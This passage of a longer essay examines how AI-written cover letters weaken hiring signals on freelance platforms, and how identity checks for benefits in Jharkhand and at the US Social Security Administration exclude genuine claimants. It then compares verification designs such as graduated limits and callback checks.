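*From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), a study of Indian engineering students, summarises the theory that a signal separates candidates only if it is harder for the less productive ones to send, not just hard for everyone. Employers also keep trusting the signal only while the people they hire turn out to be as productive as it suggested. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an episode of their economics podcast, Benzell and Fradkin imagine a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The tribe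 has no use for the lion, but killing one is much harder for the weak than for the strong. Once the tribe gets guns, the weak can kill lions too, so a kill no longer shows strength.

Suppose customers would pay £200 for an able programmer's work on a small job and £100 for a weak one's. Writing a careful letter takes £30 worth of time and effort for an able applicant, who understands the job quickly, and £120 worth for a weak one. If customers assume that anyone who writes a careful letter is able, the letter earns its writer an extra £100. Only the able applicant gains by writing one, so customers are right to trust it.

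A chatbot then cuts the cost of a careful letter to £2 for both, so both send one. If 30% of unknown applicants are able, the average applicant is worth £130, and customers offer that to all of them. After paying for her letter, the able newcomer used to make £170 and now makes £128. The weak newcomer used to make £100 and now also makes £128.

An unknown applicant has an established rival with 40 good reviews, which a chatbot can't supply, so customers still pay him £200. Customers used to consider them equals, but now she has to charge £130 to compete. If she can earn £150 elsewhere, she stops applying, and the average quality of unknown applicants falls further. If she keeps applying but loses the jobs to him, she gets no reviews and is still unknown next year.

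An able applicant without credentials or contacts may not be able to overcome institutions' distrust by writing a better letter. In the mathematical model in Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they start using it for less demanding letters. Over some range of quality, a weak applicant with AI can improve a letter with less effort than an able one writing by hand. A slightly better letter therefore doesn't prove ability. The able applicant has to write a much better one, which may take more effort than the recognition is worth to her.

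### What customers paid for a tailored letter

This argument assumes that letters were informative before chatbots and became less so afterwards. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested both assumptions on Freelancer.com, a large website where people and firms hire freelancers for short digital jobs. They examined about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each application consisted of a price and a short letter.

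To measure tailoring, they had a language model mark letters 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five asked how far the letter engaged with the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, English and tone. The five tailoring questions counted double, but a letter scored zero on them if it was nearly identical to another by the same person. The final scale ran from 0 to 18.

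Before ChatGPT, the average applicant applied about a minute and a half after opening the job post, with a cover letter of 89 words. Applicants who spent longer wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Even a letter that took two minutes therefore gave customers useful information about the applicant.

Galdin and Silbert then used customers' actual choices to estimate how much a better letter was worth, measured as the price cut that would have raised an applicant's chances equally. The table gives the equivalent price cut for a letter and for a reputation score, each one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average. It covers only applications that customers seem to have considered.

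| Applicant's advantage | Equivalent price cut before ChatGPT | Equivalent price cut after 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better-tailored letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Before ChatGPT, the average asking price was about $149, so a good letter was worth a substantial discount. The value of a good letter then fell by 42%, while the value of a good reputation rose by 65%. Tailored letters also stopped predicting who would finish the job with a five-star rating, though the later sample has only 1,659 completed hires.

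Some of the shift towards reputation may have a cause other than distrust of letters. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the website ranks applicants mainly by reputation. Customers who read only the top of a longer list will favour established workers whatever they think of letters. Newcomers at the bottom of the list are at a disadvantage either way.

### The simulated loss to able workers

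The best-known figures from this study come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to estimate each applicant's ability and the lowest price she would accept for the job. They then simulated the same market with letters that take no effort to write and so carry no information.

In the simulation, customers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Without informative letters, customers relied more on price, and more able workers tended to need to charge more. Workers who were both able and expensive lost the most, with 24% fewer hires. The simulation assumes that letters lose all their value, but in the real market of 2024 they kept more than half of it. These figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to what happened.

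In the simulation, newcomers who had never won a job on the site got 6.7% fewer hires, while workers with high reputations got 2.2% more. Able workers also lost out, so able newcomers belong to both losing groups. Reputation is a poor substitute for the lost information, since the applicant traits customers could see, including reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability.

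Customers ended up very slightly better off, because a 5% fall in average pay more than made up for the weaker workers. Workers as a group lost 4%. In terms of the threshold formula, customers bear almost none of the harm from turning away an able stranger, so they have little reason to find a better way of recognising her. A firm that hires permanent staff has more to lose from choosing badly.

### The website's own letter-writer

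In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter with one click. Only members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job post.

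Members' letters became better tailored when they had access, relative to those of members without it. The improvement was greatest among those whose earlier letters had been generic. Access may also have raised their chance of a reply by about 5%, but that estimate depended on the method of analysis.

After the tool launched, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52% across the whole market. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, so an applicant who still wrote her own letters lost much of the benefit. The drop was larger among customers who had recently hired in the same field, possibly because they noticed sooner that good letters had become common.

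Over the same period, the link between reputation and replies became 22% stronger, and Cui and colleagues think this may favour established workers over newcomers. The September 2025 version of their paper had put the increase at about 5% and found no increase in reputation's influence on final hiring decisions, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size. Total hiring and pay didn't change measurably.

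Most people sent the tool's draft with little or no editing, but effort still seemed to help. When a worker spent one standard deviation more time on a draft than she usually did, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two thirds of the average rate for such letters. She may have edited more carefully when the job suited her, which would explain part of the difference.

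Both studies used Freelancer.com, so they aren't independent evidence about employers elsewhere. The site gives every applicant a reputation score, and its jobs are small. A firm recruiting a trainee has no such score and may rely on a degree or a recommendation instead.

### When help with writing helps the reader

The programmer might understand the job perfectly but describe it in clumsy English. In that case, software that improves her letter gives the customer better information about her.

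In 2021, before ChatGPT, another online job market offered writing software to a random half of 480,948 people signing up. The software pointed out mistakes and suggested clearer wording for their profiles, which serve as CVs. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) report in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* that the offer made newcomers 8% more likely to find work. The weakest writers improved the most. Fewer than a fifth of the approved members came from English-speaking countries.

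Employers rated the workers they hired almost identically, at about 8.84 out of ten, whether or not software had helped with their writing. If good writing had mainly been a signal of ability, employers should have been less satisfied with the workers who had help. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that good writing mattered because it made applicants' real qualities easier to see. However, their test could have missed a small drop in the quality of the extra hires. The software also only corrected what people had written, whereas a chatbot can write the whole text.

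*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its model, a letter's quality depends on the writer's effort and expertise, the boost she gets from AI, and chance. The effect on the reader depends on whether experts or non-experts get the bigger boost.

Suppose an expert's letter scores 70 and a non-expert's scores 50 (the scores here are invented). If AI adds five points to the expert's letter and 20 to the non-expert's, the gap shrinks from 20 points to five, and the reader can hardly tell them apart. Now suppose both write in a second language, and the expert scores 50 and the non-expert 45. If AI lets the expert express what she knows and adds 25 points to her letter, but adds only ten to the non-expert's, the gap grows from five points to 20. In the model, non-experts can even gain so much that a polished letter suggests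 its writer is not an expert.

To see which case is more common, Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in 2023. Each participant pitched for a job that matched his experience and for one that didn't, with and without ChatGPT. People with hiring experience then judged who was qualified, knowing which writers had access to ChatGPT. In a parallel experiment, people with investing experience judged pitches for business ideas.

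Giving writers access to ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4–9% on average. It improved weak pitches much more than strong ones, so they looked alike. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more than non-experts, and the judges became more accurate. A ban on AI help could therefore make the most capable second-language applicants harder to recognise.

The participants came from an online survey panel, and no real job was at stake. On the podcast, Fradkin argued that the percentages shouldn't be applied to real hiring, and Cowgill agreed that the paper was a proof of concept. The finding about second-language writers needs to be tested with real vacancies.

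*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, describes an experiment that came closer to real recruitment. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A random half could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the firm marked each letter without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

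ChatGPT improved the students' application letters by about 0.2 standard deviations, with larger gains among the weakest. But it mostly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters chose whom to interview largely on clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. ChatGPT removed more than a third of the language errors but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The students who used it weren't significantly more likely to get an interview, though the study was small and could have missed a moderate effect. They used GPT-3.5, and newer models may better explain why a particular person wants a particular job.

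Abbas Nejad and colleagues then showed some of the letters to 401 other recruiters, who were no better than chance at telling which ones ChatGPT had helped write. When the researchers revealed which letters had ChatGPT's help, average marks stayed the same, but recruiters gave the best unaided letters higher marks and more invitations. An applicant who writes an excellent letter by herself therefore gains from it only if the recruiter knows she did, and she has no easy way to prove it.

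### What readers rely on instead

Readers who trust letters less look for other evidence. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, judges wanted 6–9% more of the costlier evidence, such as background investigations, when applicants had access to ChatGPT. Such an investigation would find very little about the self-taught programmer.

A recommendation is harder to fake because the person who gives it risks their own reputation. A professor writing for Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, argues that recommendations will therefore gain value as other signals lose it. This is an opinion, but a plausible one, and it is bad news for anyone who doesn't know a professor or a manager. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* cites a survey by Armstrong and Metaxa of 448 computer science students at three universities in Philadelphia, in which only referrals and family income predicted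 who had received job offers, while practising for coding tests with free materials did not.

Judging applicants by degrees and jobs at well-known employers creates a similar bias, since people with money and connections get them more easily. Newer credentials may be more accessible. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a hiring experiment, found that short certificates in AI skills could make up for a missing bachelor's degree. But Spence's condition applies to these certificates too, so if a chatbot can pass the course, the certificate will lose its value as a signal, as the letter did.

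It is better to let the programmer show her work. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin's suggestion that a customer hire someone for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest. This trial takes time and money, which the customer used to save by reading letters.

### Gates that closed

Archives, magazines and funders also judge strangers by what they write, and some have restricted submissions. These institutions have explained their decisions, but there is little evidence of how many genuine outsiders lost the chance to submit.

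arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, that chatbots had made them quick to write, and that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. A review is also one of the few kinds of paper that someone can write without a laboratory or a research budget. The outsider can still publish one, but she has to get through peer review before arXiv will show it to anyone.

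In January 2026, arXiv also tightened its endorsement rule, which requires new authors to have some form of backing before they can post. A university or research institute email address used to be enough for many of them. Now they must also have a paper on arXiv in the same field, or else get a personal endorsement from an established arXiv author. Independent researchers without such an address already needed a personal endorsement, so the change mainly affects first-time authors at institutions. A doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv can ask the supervisor for one, but a student in a department where nobody posts there has to write to strangers, who may well suspect that a chatbot wrote her email. arXiv doesn't appear to have published figures on how many people gave up on posting.

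*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that pays for stories and accepts them from anyone, closed to submissions on 20 February 2023. It had received about 500 machine-written stories that month and about 700 genuine ones. Its editor, Neil Clarke, attributed the machine-written stories largely to people from outside science fiction who were following online advice about making easy money. He resisted proposals such as a submission fee, which would also keep out genuine authors, and worried about new barriers for unknown writers and those abroad. The magazine reopened to everyone the following month. The closure directly delayed newcomers by a few weeks, so it is better evidence of how quickly a publisher can shut out unknown writers than of lasting exclusion.

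Journalism editors have also had reason to be wary of unknown writers. In August 2025, *Wired* and *Business Insider* were among several publications that removed articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, who appears to have been invented. This one case doesn't show how many genuine first-time writers editors now ignore. A sensible editor might ask a new contributor for a video call, which would take an honest one ten minutes. A busy editor might commission only people he already knows, and newcomers would get no reply.

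Funders' responses have affected outsiders in very different ways. In September 2025, the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research funder, began limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year. It said AI tools could let people submit large numbers of applications, and that one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few researchers had ever submitted more than six a year, so the limit hardly affects a newcomer with one good idea, and it may give reviewers more time to read her application.

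A foundation that accepts applications only by invitation excludes everyone it doesn't already know. Many private foundations did this long before chatbots, so AI isn't the only reason for it, but a surge in fluent applications gives other foundations a reason to do the same. If the food bank's usual funder did, the new treasurer couldn't apply without an invitation, however good the application.

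## Identity checks that genuine claimants fail

Someone claiming a pension or a food ration can apply only to the state, whereas an outsider ignored by one funder can write to another. Public offices check claimants' identity because criminals claim benefits in other people's names or divert payments to their own accounts. Suppose a retired home carer in a small American town claims a survivor's benefit after her husband dies. She let her driving licence expire when she sold the car, her phone only makes calls, and the nearest benefits office is two hours away. She is entitled to the money but could fail the identity check at several points.

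### The steps of a check

An identity check usually has three steps. First, the claimant gives evidence of who she is, either a document or details that match an official record. Next, the checker compares her with that evidence, by eye or by matching her face or fingerprints with a stored copy. If she isn't there in person, software then runs a live test, looking for signs that the camera is pointing at a living person rather than a photograph, a mask or a generated video.

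In a remote identity check, as the US General Services Administration (GSA) describes it, the claimant photographs her identity card and then her face. Software compares the two pictures and checks that the card looks genuine, and the personal details she gave are checked against consumer history and other records.

People without documents fail these checks at the first step. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) cites a World Bank estimate that a billion people have no official proof of identity, and notes that the poor and marginalised are the most likely to lack it. The carer has a document, but software may reject an expired licence as it would a forged one.

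A claimant can also fail because two records spell her name differently. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US public pensions and disability benefits, compares reports from employers, prisons and state governments with its master file of names. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), four of the agency's systems handled almost 13.9 billion such reports in five years and couldn't match 1.3 billion, or 9%. The auditors picked 30 unmatched reports and found that better rules could have matched all of them, and that the rules agency staff use by hand would have matched 26.

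Strict matching can harm claimants and let wrong payments through. If an employer's wage report doesn't match, the agency puts it in a holding file, and the worker's pension may not reflect those earnings until someone links them to her. In one case, software rejected a death report over a spelling difference like "Ginnie" and "Jinnie", and the agency overpaid about $46,908. The auditors chose the 30 reports by judgement rather than at random, so they can't show how many of the 1.3 billion concern real people with a misspelt name.

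Other people lack a suitable phone. A selfie check needs a working camera, and a passcode check needs a phone number the office has on file. Muralidharan and colleagues found that passcodes were meant to be the alternative for Indians whose fingerprint checks failed, but few people on food rations had a phone number reliably linked to their identity record.

Genuine claimants may fail the second step because their bodies have changed. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that Sukra Oram enrolled her fingerprints in India's national identity system but could no longer use them after her hands changed with age. She died at 82 without recovering her benefits.

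People have to centre their face in a frame on the screen for the live test, which is hard for someone who can't see it. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, says that photographing a document and taking a selfie also assume sight. It links the spread of these steps to real growth in AI-enabled fraud, and notes that the face check can be far easier to use with spoken or other non-visual guidance.

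People who fail a remote identity check usually have to go to an office. Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) reports the SSA's statement that 15,000 Alaskans a year need a replacement Social Security card and often travel long distances at high cost to get it. The agency has sent mobile teams to remote areas and planned to take card requests online.

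Small failure rates at each step add up. If 97% of genuine claimants have the right document, 95% of those match the record and 90% of those pass the selfie check, only 83% get through. These figures are invented, and real failures probably cluster, because a poor, elderly claimant is more likely than others to have an old document, a cheap phone and worn fingerprints. Clustering reduces the total number of people who fail, but those who fail one check are then likely to fail the next as well.

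### Fingerprints for food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how identity checks affect genuine claimants comes from the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand. India's Public Distribution System supplies subsidised food to about 800 million people through ration shops, whose dealers receive grain from the government. Economists call the share of this grain that never reaches its intended recipients leakage. In Jharkhand, leakage fell from more than 80% in the 2000s to about 20% by early 2017.

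The state tried to reduce it further with Aadhaar, a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. It put electronic machines in the ration shops, and households had to link their ration cards to an Aadhaar number and scan a fingerprint each time they collected food. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts got the system. It started in 87 of them about nine months before the other 45, so a household survey could compare areas with and without it. The sample represented 15.1 million people.

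Fingerprint checks alone didn't reduce leakage. They increased exclusion by 2.4%, mostly among households that hadn't linked their cards when the system began. People also made more wasted trips to the shop, presumably because their fingerprints failed.

The lack of any gain makes sense given how the grain went missing. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a series of articles debating the results with the experimenters, Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi, economists who had earlier surveyed 890 households in the state, point out that at most 3% of ration cards were fake, so impostors can't have caused much of the 20% leakage. Dealers mainly took a cut of genuine customers' rations or kept the grain of people who hadn't collected it. A fingerprint confirms a customer's identity but doesn't show whether the dealer gave her 20 kilos or 15. The dealers also had no reason to change,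 because the government still sent them the full amount every month.

That changed in July 2017, when the state began what it called reconciliation. If the fingerprint records showed that a customer hadn't collected her 20 kilos, the government sent the dealer 20 kilos less the following month. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food people received.

| Period | Share of the cut in grain that came from leakage | Share that came from genuine recipients |
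|---|---|---|
| First month | 66% | 34% |
| All four months | 51% | 49% |

About half of the cut was food that people would otherwise have received, but only the household survey showed this. The whole cut looked like a saving in the state's accounts.

Part of the harm arose because the government charged dealers for all the grain that had gone uncollected since their machines arrived, up to 11 months earlier. On paper, the average dealer in the early areas held more than 7.7 tonnes, about a month's supply, but many had already sold or otherwise disposed of it. Some told customers that no grain had come. In the first month, about 1.6 million more people than usual in those areas got nothing. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the reform.

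The rule also gave dealers a reason to turn away people whose fingerprint scans failed. Drèze and colleagues describe a widow living alone whose rough fingertips the machine couldn't read. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, because it cost him nothing. After reconciliation, any rice he gave her without a scan came out of his own stock.

Poorer, less educated and lower-caste households were the least likely to have linked their cards, and they lost more than others. In 2017 the state also cancelled between 300,000 and 1.16 million unlinked cards as fake, according to its own varying counts. The experimenters' survey found that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. Drèze and colleagues report that nobody told the cardholders about the cancellations or explained them. Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old whose family's card was among those cancelled, died that September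 after prolonged hunger.

The state suspended reconciliation within four months, after complaints from dealers and recipients, and reintroduced it in August 2018. The two teams disagree about what would have happened if it had continued. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar argue that most of the harm came from the transition and that the balance between savings and losses can change over time. They used differences in how much stock early and late areas had built up on paper to estimate the effect of starting every dealer at zero. In that estimate, leakage would still have fallen, though by less, with no significant loss to recipients.

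Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) reply that a reduction lasting a few weeks is not much of an achievement, and that the experimenters keep promising benefits from the next reform each time one fails. They consider the estimate of a fresh start very speculative. Neither side had data from after August 2018, so the improvement remains a forecast.

The evidence that leakage fell is still good. Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so it wasn't part of the randomised trial, but sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state didn't reconcile, showed no similar drop. The cuts were also deeper in areas that had used the machines longer. Before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas expected the bribe for a ration-shop licence to fall by 72%, which suggests they thought skimming grain would get harder. But the critics show that the state achieved this reduction partly by taking food from people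 entitled to it.

### Telephone claims to Social Security

The carer in the example would have seen the rules for her claim change repeatedly in the spring of 2025. On 18 March, the Social Security Administration announced in *Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements and Expedites Direct Deposit Changes* (2025) that people claiming benefits or changing the bank account for their payments would no longer be able to prove their identity by phone. From 31 March, they would have to use the agency's website or, if they couldn't, visit an office (Hussein 2025, for the Associated Press). A leaked memo quoted in the Latin Times shows that officials expected delays and knew the plan would affect vulnerable people.

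About a week later, the Social Security Administration (2025) postponed the start to 14 April and exempted claims for disability benefits, Medicare (health insurance mainly for older people) and a benefit for people with very low incomes. It argued that staff had other chances to verify those claimants. The carer would still have had to make the journey for her survivor's benefit. In a further notice, the Social Security Administration (2025) allowed people to make every kind of claim by phone again. Software would look for unusual patterns in the claimant's account, and only people it flagged would have to come in.

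The Social Security Administration expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year, or 1.6%, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). Staff held each claim for up to three business days so that software could check it. After internal objections, the agency limited the check to retirement, survivors' and family claims.

By the middle of May the software had checked more than 110,000 claims. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025), based on internal documents, reported that it had flagged fewer than 1% and that only two claims had a high probability of being fraudulent. (DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.) A memo of 9 May from the Social Security Administration (2025), which the agency later released under freedom of information law, puts that number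 at zero. By either count, far more people waited than were found likely to be committing fraud.

The memo also says the hold had caused a 25% drop in field offices' ability to process phone claims for retirement benefits on time. Some news outlets reported this as a 25% slowdown in processing, which isn't quite the same. The agency already had more than 140,000 retirement claims over 60 days old, in a year of record applications, so the hold can't have caused the whole backlog.

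If each of the two suspect claims would have cost $20,000 before anyone noticed, stopping both saved $40,000, or about 36 cents for each claim held. By this rough estimate, the hold was worthwhile only if waiting did the average claimant less than 36 cents of harm. Some people who apply well before they need the money would hardly notice a three-day wait, but a new widow would. The estimate leaves out any fraud that the check deterred or the software failed to flag, neither of which anyone measured.

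The official who wrote the memo recommended ending the hold, and the agency did so within days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). The agency kept the software and said it would refine it to flag only the most suspicious claims. This sensible correction came quickly because the agency had measured both the fraud the check found and the delays it caused.

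### Changing a bank account by phone

Suspicion is more justified when a caller asks to change where a benefit is paid, because a criminal who succeeds takes a pensioner's monthly income. The Social Security Administration's inspector general found that staff hadn't always properly verified 25,638 callers who asked for such a change (NTD, *Social Security Misdirected an Estimated $2.2 Million in Benefit Payments, Audit Reveals*).

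A DOGE engineer said on television that 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters, and Elon Musk and Vice President JD Vance repeated similar claims. The Social Security Administration had actually found that 40% of its direct-deposit fraud involved phone calls. Suppose 100,000 people phone to change bank details and criminals make 100 fraudulent changes, 40 of them by phone. Then 40% of the fraud happens by phone, but only 0.04% of the callers are fraudsters.

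The agency said its new tools had flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers between 29 March and 26 April because a requested change failed a security measure, and had saved an estimated $19.9 million. Leland Dudek, its former acting commissioner, spoke of 20,000 "fraudulent attempts". But the carer would also fail a security measure if she had no online account.

The agency's main argument was that up to 72% of the flagged people didn't resubmit their requests, which a spokesperson called a strong indicator that many weren't legitimate. But people who can't use the website or reach an office also tend to give up when a check stops them, just as criminals do. At least 28% of the flagged people, or about 5,600 of the 20,000, tried again, and most of those were probably genuine. Nobody has reported how many of the rest were genuine. If the savings estimate of $19.9 million treats every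 abandoned request as fraud prevented, it includes benefits that real pensioners kept receiving in their old accounts.

In July 2025 the agency proposed extending the online-or-in-person rule to four more phone services. Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security plans new restrictions for its phone line, citing fraud* (2025) quotes the campaigner Nancy Altman calling the proposal "Groundhog Day". The agency soon backed down, and according to AARP, which represents older Americans, the rule then applied only to people changing their bank details. The requirements for these callers were unclear for a time. Government Executive (2025) reported that the agency had told regulators it no longer required a PIN from them, while its staff instructions still required employees to ask for one.

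The requirement was still in place in 2026. PolicyRisk's *SSA Bans Phone Changes for Secure Benefit Updates* summarises an official notice, open for comments until 30 April, under which a caller must first get an eight-digit PIN through her online account or prove her identity in person. The PIN lasts three hours. The carer, who would be phoning because she can't use the website, can't get a PIN without it. For suspicious claims, a staff instruction from the Social Security Administration temporarily restored in-person checks after its integrity office found weaknesses in the process. Calls to the national number got through much faster in 2026, in 5.6 minutes on average, but this helps people with general questions more than it helps someone without a PIN.

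### Remote face matching

A selfie check saves people a trip to an office if it recognises them. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the US General Services Administration, tested five commercial products. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and faces for each product, in random order. The researchers reviewed each case by hand to exclude fraud, so almost all the remaining rejections were of genuine users, which the paper calls false negatives. People could be rejected at any stage, for reasons including a blurred picture, a problem with the card, or a failed face match or liveness test.

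| Product's code name | Genuine people rejected | Range treated as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

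Even the best product rejected about one genuine person in ten, and the worst rejected more than half. So the choice of product mattered more than any measured difference between groups, as with AI-text detectors.

Fatima and colleagues call a product equitable if every group's rate falls inside the range, which is a weak standard when the range is wide. Under Marmot's range, one group could have a rate of 7% and another 14%, and the product would still pass. The ranges are wide because some groups were small, so "equitable" means only that the study found no clear difference. For three other products, the rates for people with the darkest skin were also close to the upper limit. Hedgehog passes for every group because its failure rates are similar across groups.

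The study probably understates how many members of the public would fail. Everyone in it had a driving licence or a state identity card, and the results leave out people who gave up partway. The carer, with her expired licence and basic phone, couldn't have taken part. But participants had nothing at stake and never learned whether they had passed, so they had less reason to take careful pictures. A real service may also allow a second attempt. If half of the people Marmot rejected passed on a second try, its rejection rate would fall to about 5%.

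The researchers defend the technology by arguing that visiting an office is less convenient and that a check asking only for a name, date of birth and Social Security number is easier to cheat. That argument needs evidence of how many impostors each product would stop, which the study didn't report.

GSA once said it wouldn't add facial recognition to Login.gov, the account that Americans use for many government services, because of concerns about equity. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that GSA later began adding face matching to meet federal identity standards. GSA said that its supplier's algorithm was among the best in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Those tests cover only how well algorithms match faces in existing pictures, but a claimant also has to take a usable picture of her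 ID card at home.

### Fraud stopped and people lost

| Control | Fraud prevented | Genuine people lost |
|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand, fingerprint checks alone | No fall in leakage | Exclusion up 2.4%, and more wasted trips |
| Jharkhand, with reconciliation added | Leakage fell for a few months; later effect not measured | 1.5–2 million lost food at some point in the reforms |
| SSA, three-day hold on phone claims | Two likely frauds at most in over 110,000 claims; deterrence not measured | On-time processing down 25%; people who gave up not measured |
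| SSA, checks on changes of bank account | $19.9 million by the agency's estimate; confirmed fraud not measured | Over 20,000 numbers flagged; genuine share not measured |
| Remote face matching, five products | Not measured | 10.5–53.1% rejected; people who dropped out not measured |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since losing a month of food is far worse than failing a selfie check in a study. Only the Jharkhand researchers measured both sides properly, by comparing the state's records of grain sent with what households said they had received. The SSA could do something similar by writing to a random sample of the people it flagged and never heard from again, using the addresses it already holds, to ask whether they had tried to change their bank account.

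## Verification designs and whom they leave out

The carer with the expired licence can't pass a check that requires a current photo document and a phone with a camera. If the benefits office accepted a statement from her doctor instead, she would pass, and an impostor would have to find a doctor willing to lie. Two checks can stop much the same fraud and still turn away different honest people. Five questions help to compare them:

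- Who can't pass the check, however honest they are?
- What does it cost an honest newcomer in money, time and delay?
- What does each attempt cost a fraudster?
- What does it reveal about the person, and to whom?
- What happens after a mistake?

The burdens a check places on honest people and on criminals matter mainly in relation to each other. The joiner and a criminal would pay the same £10 fee, but a phone call to confirm her bank details takes her two minutes and stops his fraud.

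### Checking the claim instead of the person

The property company's clerk only needed to know whether the joiner's bank details had really changed, not who she was. A call to the number on file reveals nothing new about her, and a criminal who had broken into her mailbox would also have to take over her phone. If she doesn't pick up, the payment is held until she does.

Some criminals take over phone numbers. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for identity checks, therefore recommend checking whether a number has recently moved to a new device and how long the subscription has existed. Someone who has recently arrived in the country and has a new SIM card looks suspicious on both counts.

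If the only phone number for a supplier is the one on her invoice, the customer may still be able to check the claim using its own information. A site manager who watched a plasterer finish a ceiling can confirm the invoice without seeing any of the plasterer's papers. A public office can write to the address it already holds. NIST's rules let an applicant help prove who she is by returning a code from a letter. She has 21 days to return it in most of the United States, compared with ten minutes for a code sent by phone. The carer can do this without a camera, but a homeless claimant would need someone to take in the letter.

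### Authentication that the provider sets up

The joiner could publish her own SPF and DKIM records, or her hosting company could do it for her when she buys the domain. Many hosts already do something similar for websites by automatically installing free security certificates from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, so shopkeepers don't need to know about certificates to have one.

A default can do harm on the same scale, as when Bluehost's faulty SPF record spread to tens of thousands of domains. But a host can fix its default once for everyone, whereas few of the domain owners Czybik and colleagues emailed about errors fixed them.

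This design costs an honest newcomer nothing and reveals only her domain, which appears in her email anyway. A fraudster can buy a domain from the same host and use it at no extra cost. The design stops him from sending mail in her name and removes one reason for blocking her, but it doesn't show that she is trustworthy. Clubs that write from a free webmail address don't benefit when they send newsletters through another company's servers.

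### Graduated limits

Graduated limits let a stranger do small things with little or no verification, and add checks as the sums or volumes grow. European payment rules let a buyer's bank skip the extra confirmation step for online payments of up to €30, as long as it asks again after five such payments or €100 in total. Indian banks can open a "small account" for someone with no official documents, using a photograph and a signature or thumbprint made in front of a bank officer. The balance can't exceed 50,000 rupees, and the holder has a year to apply for official documents.

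Volume limits follow the same principle. Outsiders propose changes to open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify, through pull requests. In 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of this software, let projects limit pull requests from outsiders and exempt people they trust (Robles and German, 2026, *Open Source Stewardship Communities*). Apache DataFusion, a database project, set a limit after some people sent more than ten in a day (Lamb, 2026, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*). Such a limit hardly affects a newcomer with one repair to offer. It has to count people, though, because a limit that counts internet addresses penalises strangers who share one, unless the website can recognise shared addresses as Cloudflare does.

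### A first invoice under a block and under limits

Suppose the plasterer who arrived in the country last year sends the property company his first invoice, £420 for a bathroom ceiling. He is a sole trader and writes from a webmail address.

Under a blanket block, the company's software rejects every invoice from a supplier who isn't on its approved list. To join the list, the plasterer needs a company registration number, a bank letter and two references from British customers. He has no registration number and, after a single job, no references. His £420 invoice stays unpaid until somebody makes an exception. If one in 100 such invoices is fraudulent, blocking his saves the company an expected £4.20.

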